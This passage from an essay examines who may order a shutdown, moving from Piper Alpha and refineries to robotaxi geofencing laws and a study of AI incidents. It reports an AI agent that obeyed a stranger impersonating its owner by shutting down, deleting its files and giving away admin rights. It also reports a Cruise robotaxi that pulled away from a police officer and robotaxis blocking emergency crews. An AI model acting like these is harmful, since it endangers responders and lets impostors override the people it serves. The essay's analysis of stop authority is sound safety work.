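Cullen also found a reluctance to lose output. A needless shutdown would certainly have reduced Claymore's production, whereas the danger from carrying on was uncertain and was to another platform. Claymore's manager wanted to consult the company's office in Aberdeen before deciding.

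These problems need different remedies. Letting the superintendent order a shutdown would solve the lack of authority, but would not help if the superintendent also believed that Piper's valves had closed. An automatic signal between the platforms' shutdown systems could alert the other platforms if a radio room were wrecked. If production had to stop whenever a connected platform sent a mayday, the manager would not have to weigh lost output against lives during the emergency. Cullen recommended that operators agree their emergency procedures with the other installations on the same pipeline.

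An earlier shutdown might not have saved Piper, because the gas pipelines held a great deal of gas under pressure and nobody could have emptied them in twenty minutes. But it would probably have reduced the amount of oil reaching the fire, which might have given people more time to escape.

On Piper itself, staff had switched the fire pumps from automatic to manual starting so that they could not suck in divers working below. The crew had the authority to start the pumps, but could not do so after the explosion because fire and smoke kept people from reaching the controls.

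### Giving the lift to the firefighters

Under the American lift code, ASME A17.1, a smoke detector near the lift doors or a key switch in the lobby cancels passengers' calls and sends the cars nonstop to the main exit floor, where they open their doors and stay. If the smoke is on that floor, the cars go to another one that the designers chose in advance.

A firefighter can then take control of a car by turning a key inside it. The call buttons on the landings no longer affect the car. When it reaches a floor, the doors open only while the firefighter holds down a button, and they close again if the firefighter lets go before they are fully open. The firefighter can therefore look through a gap and retreat from a burning corridor.

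The ranking works because it is wired into the lift, so nobody has to argue for it during the fire. The lift also takes its passengers to an exit, so they usually benefit from losing control of it. But someone waiting upstairs in a wheelchair loses the lift too, and may depend on a firefighter to bring it back.

A warehouse could use a similar key to settle the dispute between a safety officer who wants every robot to stop and a fire brigade that wants the main aisle clear. Turning the key could send the robots to marked parking places outside the aisle, after which only the fire officer could move them. The site would have to decide in advance whether a worker's stop button would still override the key. It probably should, because a worker standing next to a robot may see somebody in its path.

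### Who may shut down a refinery

Deciding whose order counts is harder when stopping is itself dangerous. On 6 August 2012, workers at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, found a leaking pipe. Staff investigated it for more than two hours while the unit kept running. The pipe then ruptured, and a cloud of flammable vapour engulfed 19 employees. All of them escaped, either before the cloud caught fire or as it did.

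Perez explains that federal law assigns emergency shutdown to "qualified operators". An employee who sees the hazard has only the right to refuse work that they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them. Refusing protects that employee but does not stop the unit.

After the fire, California wrote a refinery rule that took effect in 2017. Employers must guarantee every employee the authority to recommend a partial or complete shutdown because of a process safety hazard. The qualified operator in charge of the unit must have the authority to order one.

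This division makes sense for a refinery, which, like a chemical plant, has to shut down in the right order. A cleaner may be the first to smell gas but not know which pump has to keep running. The qualified operator knows that, and doesn't need a manager's permission to act.

The weak point is that the cleaner has to find the operator, and the operator has to take the warning seriously. The rule removes one obstacle that delayed the shutdown at Claymore, because the person who knows how to stop the unit also has the authority to do so. But an operator can still be reluctant to lose production. A refinery could reduce that risk by recording every recommendation, along with the operator's answer and reasons.

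Officials outside a plant often have less power than its own operator. According to Perez, a US workplace safety inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, and the Secretary of Labor has to ask a federal court for an order. The US aviation regulator can act faster. On 13 March 2019, three days after the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, it grounded the model with immediate effect. China had grounded it two days earlier. The US regulator let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing, which was the only sensible way to stop them. It lifted the ban in November 2020, after specifying the corrections each aircraft needed before flying again.

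### A button that anyone could press

Giving everyone the authority to stop a machine doesn't ensure that anyone will. In the escalator death near Boston in February 2026, every passer-by had that authority, but none used it.

Perez's account helps explain why. The man fell shortly before 5 a.m., and many of the people who passed used the stairs alongside. Two of them pulled at him briefly, then moved on. The first call for help came after about twenty minutes, and a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21.

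The two who pulled at him were evidently willing to help, but they may not have noticed the button or thought that they could control the moving steps. Others may have been unsure what they were seeing or assumed that somebody else would deal with it. Since nobody in particular had the job of stopping the escalator, a camera operator or an automatic sensor would have been a useful addition to the button. A sensor that detects an unusual load on the steps could stop the escalator even if nobody understood what was happening.

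Anyone should still be able to stop an escalator. If the button had needed a staff key, the two people who tried to help could not have used it even if they had thought of it. A reasonable general rule is to let anyone stop a machine that is safe when stopped, and to let fewer people restart it. If stopping a machine is dangerous, anyone should be able to raise the alarm, and someone who knows the shutdown sequence should always be within reach.

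### Robotaxis at emergency scenes

A robotaxi may get instructions from its passenger, its company's remote staff, a police officer in the road and a fire commander two streets away. Some instructions are given without words, such as a row of flares, which keeps drivers out only if they understand what it means.

On 8 July 2026, the head of the US vehicle safety regulator wrote to the developers of driverless vehicles about a clear pattern, over several months, of their vehicles interfering with police and other emergency crews (NHTSA, 2026). Some had driven straight into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances and firefighters. Others had failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. The regulator called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare cases that developers can leave until later.

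That is a reasonable standard, because a city has fires and crashes every day. But the letter included no incident count or rate per mile, so it doesn't show whether robotaxis get in the way more often than human drivers do.

The regulator said it would schedule meetings with developers by the end of the month to hear their solutions. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, a press release about the letter, said the agency was drafting its first major safety guidance for these developers since 2017. About a week later, Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* reported that the agency had not opened a safety investigation into the problem, though it often does for similar concerns. It was unclear how the agency would punish a company for something that could send a human driver to jail. Waymo, the apparent target of the letter, declined to comment.

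A senator had already asked the agency to investigate the remote staff who help these cars. In a March letter, Senator Markey's office (2026) summarised an inquiry into seven companies. The companies refused to disclose how often these staff intervene, and their standards for connection delays varied. Remote assistants generally don't drive, so a police officer who reaches one may find that the assistant cannot steer the car out of the way.

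### From the fire commander to the car

California has created a more direct way to give orders to a fleet: the emergency geofencing directive, an official's electronic order for driverless vehicles to leave or avoid a marked area. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules in April that let local emergency officials send these orders to the companies, which must then direct their fleets to leave within two minutes. No other driverless vehicle may enter the area until the incident is over.

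If a fire breaks out in a block of flats, an order to a machine has to pass through several people, and it can fail at each step.

| Step | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Someone at the scene reports which streets to clear | The crew is too busy with the fire |
| An authorised official marks the area and sends the directive | The official marks the wrong streets or leaves out a company |
| The company checks the directive and passes it to its cars | Its system is overloaded, or rejects a genuine order |
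| Each car receives the order | The car has lost its connection |
| Each car drives out or takes another route | A fire hose, a traffic jam or a police officer is in the way |

If each of these five steps independently worked 95 per cent of the time, the order would succeed for a given car only about 77 per cent of the time. In a large emergency the failures would probably happen together, because a single blackout could jam the streets, break connections and keep the officials busy.

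The two-minute deadline also applies only to directing the cars to leave, and they may take much longer to get out. The time starts when the company receives the message. At 25 miles per hour, a car travels about 1.3 kilometres in two minutes, so one that is several streets away when the official sends the directive could reach the fire before the company has to act. Cars still need to recognise flares and hoses themselves, especially before anybody has had time to mark an area.

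A directive may also conflict with an order on the street. For example, a fleet order may tell a car to leave while a police officer in front of it holds up a hand because a hose lies behind them. The car should normally obey the officer, who can see the hose, and tell the company why it has not left. If the officer instead waves it through a red light, the car has to recognise both the gesture and the officer's authority to give it.

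Officials also have to cancel the directive or let it expire. Otherwise the streets could stay closed to robotaxis long after the fire, much as the autopilot in *WALL-E* kept people away from Earth under an order nobody had withdrawn.

### Checking who sent the order

Anyone who could forge a directive could empty a district of robotaxis, or send hundreds of them into the surrounding streets when an ambulance needed to get through. A company must therefore authenticate each order by checking that it came from someone entitled to send it and that nobody has altered it.

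Perez gives an example of an AI agent without such a check. A stranger changed their display name to match that of the agent's owner, and the agent followed the stranger's instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges. The agent would have passed a test that measured only how readily it obeyed an order to stop.

A digital signature would be much harder to fake than a name. Each official's device would hold a secret key and use it to sign the directive, and the company could verify the signature without knowing the key. The signed message should include the time, the area and a serial number, so that nobody could record a genuine directive and reuse it the next day. The company would also need an up-to-date list of officials, because someone who has changed jobs or lost a device should no longer be able to close streets.

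Strict checks can also block genuine orders. A fire crew from a neighbouring county, for example, might arrive without the right credentials, and its order would then fail. Suppose a city issues 1,000 genuine orders a year and someone forges one more. A check that stops the forgery but rejects 2 per cent of genuine orders would block 20 of them. That could still be worthwhile if the forgery would have affected the whole city, but officials whose orders are rejected need a fast alternative, such as a dispatcher who can confirm an order by telephone.

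The amount of proof required should depend on the harm a false order could do. Asking one car to wait before entering a street does little damage, so the company might accept weak proof. An order that moves hundreds of cars needs stronger proof. A person about to be run over should be able to stop the car without proving anything, just as anyone in a factory can stop a machine by pressing its red button.

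### Telephone lines, technicians and fines

Emergency crews also need to reach a person. During the San Francisco blackout, one call to Waymo stayed on hold for 53 minutes. Since 1 July 2026, California has required driverless-car companies to answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds. Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, says the person who answers must know the vehicle's situation. The cars must also carry a two-way voice link for officials standing beside them.

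Even when someone answers quickly, there may be no one who can move the car. In August 2025, a driverless vehicle became stranded near a grass fire by Redwood City and nobody could redirect it, according to Senator Cortese's office (*Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*). A highway patrol officer took about 30 minutes to get into the vehicle and move it. Conklin (2026) notes in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* that the law did not require companies to send help to the scene.

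SB 1246, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, will require companies to dispatch a local technician immediately after a crash or a request from an emergency official, according to the text reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026). This requirement starts on 1 July 2028. If a fault affects a whole fleet, the company must tell the local authorities the location and condition of its vehicles. The law also counts traffic and parking officers from public agencies as emergency officials, so more people will be able to make these requests.

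Some commercial vehicles have no steering wheel for an officer to use. Remote staff must be able to move these vehicles as an official directs, turn them off until the official says otherwise, or put them in neutral so that people can push them. All three methods depend on a working connection.

The bill's sponsor, a trade union, originally wanted one remote worker for every five robotaxis. If all of Waymo's 3,000 or so vehicles were in service, that would mean about 600 people on duty, compared with roughly 70. The committee cited research which found that people supervised most effectively when they had five to seven vehicles. People watching only three tended to intervene too much. The people in that research watched vehicles continuously, whereas Waymo's staff answer requests, so it provides little evidence of how many staff Waymo needs. The industry argued that the state should first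 see how the 30-second rule worked. Instead of that ratio, the final law requires enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions.

A city or county can seek a penalty in court if a vehicle blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) gives the maximum as $10,000. The 30-minute threshold is high, since someone whose heart has stopped may die within minutes. An earlier draft allowed a $1,000 penalty after five minutes, but the committee thought it unrealistic to expect a technician to get through city traffic that quickly. That objection is fair if the car has broken down, but less so if it only needs an instruction to drive on.

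In ABC7 San Francisco's *Driverless cars can now get citations*, the safety expert Philip Koopman says that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company. Even the larger fines may matter less than limits on a company's permit. Suppose a company has 800 cars that each earn $300 a day. Fifty maximum fines of $10,000 would cost it $500,000. Taking half its cars off the road would cost it $120,000 a day, which would exceed $500,000 within five days.

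California's motor vehicle department could not order Cruise to shrink its robotaxi fleet in August 2023, when the company's cars were blocking emergency crews. According to the Assembly Committee on Transportation, the department could only suspend or revoke the permit, so it persuaded Cruise to halve the fleet. The 2026 rules let the department restrict a fleet's size, area or hours, and it may do so if a company ignores a geofencing directive.

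Texas also regulates robotaxis by controlling their permission to operate. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that the state's new rules require licensing and emergency response plans. According to Perez, the state must suspend, cancel or restrict a vehicle's authorisation if the vehicle is not in safe operational condition. That gives a company a strong reason to prepare, but withdrawing authorisation later doesn't move a vehicle that is blocking an ambulance.

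### What was missing in 1,213 incidents

Perez's study of AI incidents gives a rough comparison of these obstacles. Nobody stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents it retained. In 340 of those 972, or 35 per cent, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't, as with the escalator. In another 506, or 52 per cent, the technology to stop the system existed, but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to use it or require its use. In the remaining 126, the technology was missing.

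The table covers the 632 incidents in which a stop was possible in principle but either the authority or the technology was missing. The balance between the two was very different when the harm was physical.

| Type of harm | Incidents | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 139 | 92% | 8% |
| Societal | 143 | 90% | 10% |
| Informational | 286 | 83% | 17% |
| Physical | 64 | 20% | 80% |

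A law that gives someone the power to stop a system would therefore help more with a biased scoring program than with a robot that cannot detect a child in its path. But the physical category is small and mixed. Of its 51 cases of missing technology, 18 involved chatbots, mostly concerning self-harm or medical advice. Only 15 involved vehicles and nine involved robots, too few for a precise estimate of either.

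Institutions usually did the stopping when a system was stopped. Companies withdrew the system in 76 cases, public agencies intervened in 58, courts intervened in 41, and platforms or other providers cut off access in 34. A technical control inside the system stopped it in 32 cases, 13 per cent of the total. Systems that acted with little supervision were stopped more often than simple tools (32 per cent compared with 18 per cent), perhaps because people notice a misbehaving vehicle sooner than a misleading score.

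Perez found only two incidents in which a system resisted being stopped. In one, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer in San Francisco in 2022. Cruise said at the time that the car was moving to a safer place to stop. If so, the car was probably following its parking routine and gave too little weight to the officer, a much more ordinary fault than trying to escape.

### How far to trust the coding

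Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified the incidents independently. Perez had fixed the questions in advance and settled disagreements under set rules. The models agreed in about 80 per cent of the retained incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60 per cent on whether a stop would have been feasible.

Some agreement would occur by chance, particularly when most incidents belong in the same category. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.46 for what stopped the system and 0.32 for feasibility. Both values are modest, although kappa can understate agreement when one category is very common.

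Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed five of them. The models had read the same reports, so a missing detail could mislead both of them, just as a faulty gauge can mislead both an operator and a computer.

The definition of a stop also matters. In 2016 a security robot hit a small child in a California shopping mall and kept patrolling. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez doesn't count this as a stop because the harm was already done. Yet the study does count Uber's suspension of its driverless tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. Treating the two cases alike would change the total slightly.

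The finding about authority is less secure than the finding that most systems kept running. Perez classified deepfakes and similar content as cases of missing authority, reasoning that the main thing lacking was a legal duty to remove them. Someone who thought the main thing lacking was a reliable way to detect them would move many cases to the other category. There is also no figure for how often the models agreed on this distinction. The contrast between physical and other harms is so large that it would probably remain after some reclassification, but the exact percentages might change.

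### Forty sets of rules

Perez's survey of forty AI governance instruments suggests that lawmakers have not yet dealt with either gap. Seven of the instruments have binding requirements on stopping, but only three of those apply to a system while it is running. The others mostly act on a service or a licence. For instance, California's AI Transparency Act can require a company to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content, but other customers can keep using the same system.

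The three that allow a running system to be stopped give that power to different people. The European Union's AI Act gives its "stop" button to the staff who oversee a high-risk system, and no public authority can press it. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life, unless the operator has good cause to refuse. Perez doubts that a power spread across so many agencies would work in a real emergency. Vietnam lets the competent agencies require a suspension when necessary after a serious incident, and also requires developers and providers to act themselves.

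The survey leaves out laws on activities that existed before AI, such as driving, so it omits the Texas vehicle statute, which does let officials withdraw an unsafe vehicle's authorisation. Counting only the seven instruments would understate how much law already applies to machines on the road.

For AI agents, even a clear legal order may reach only part of the system. Perez lists six places where somebody could intervene, from the model and its connections to other services down to the processors and the power supply, and different companies often control them. As with OpenAI's Control Room, stopping the model may leave a program running elsewhere. To stop the whole activity, an official would need to know which companies to contact, in what order, and how each would confirm that its part had stopped.
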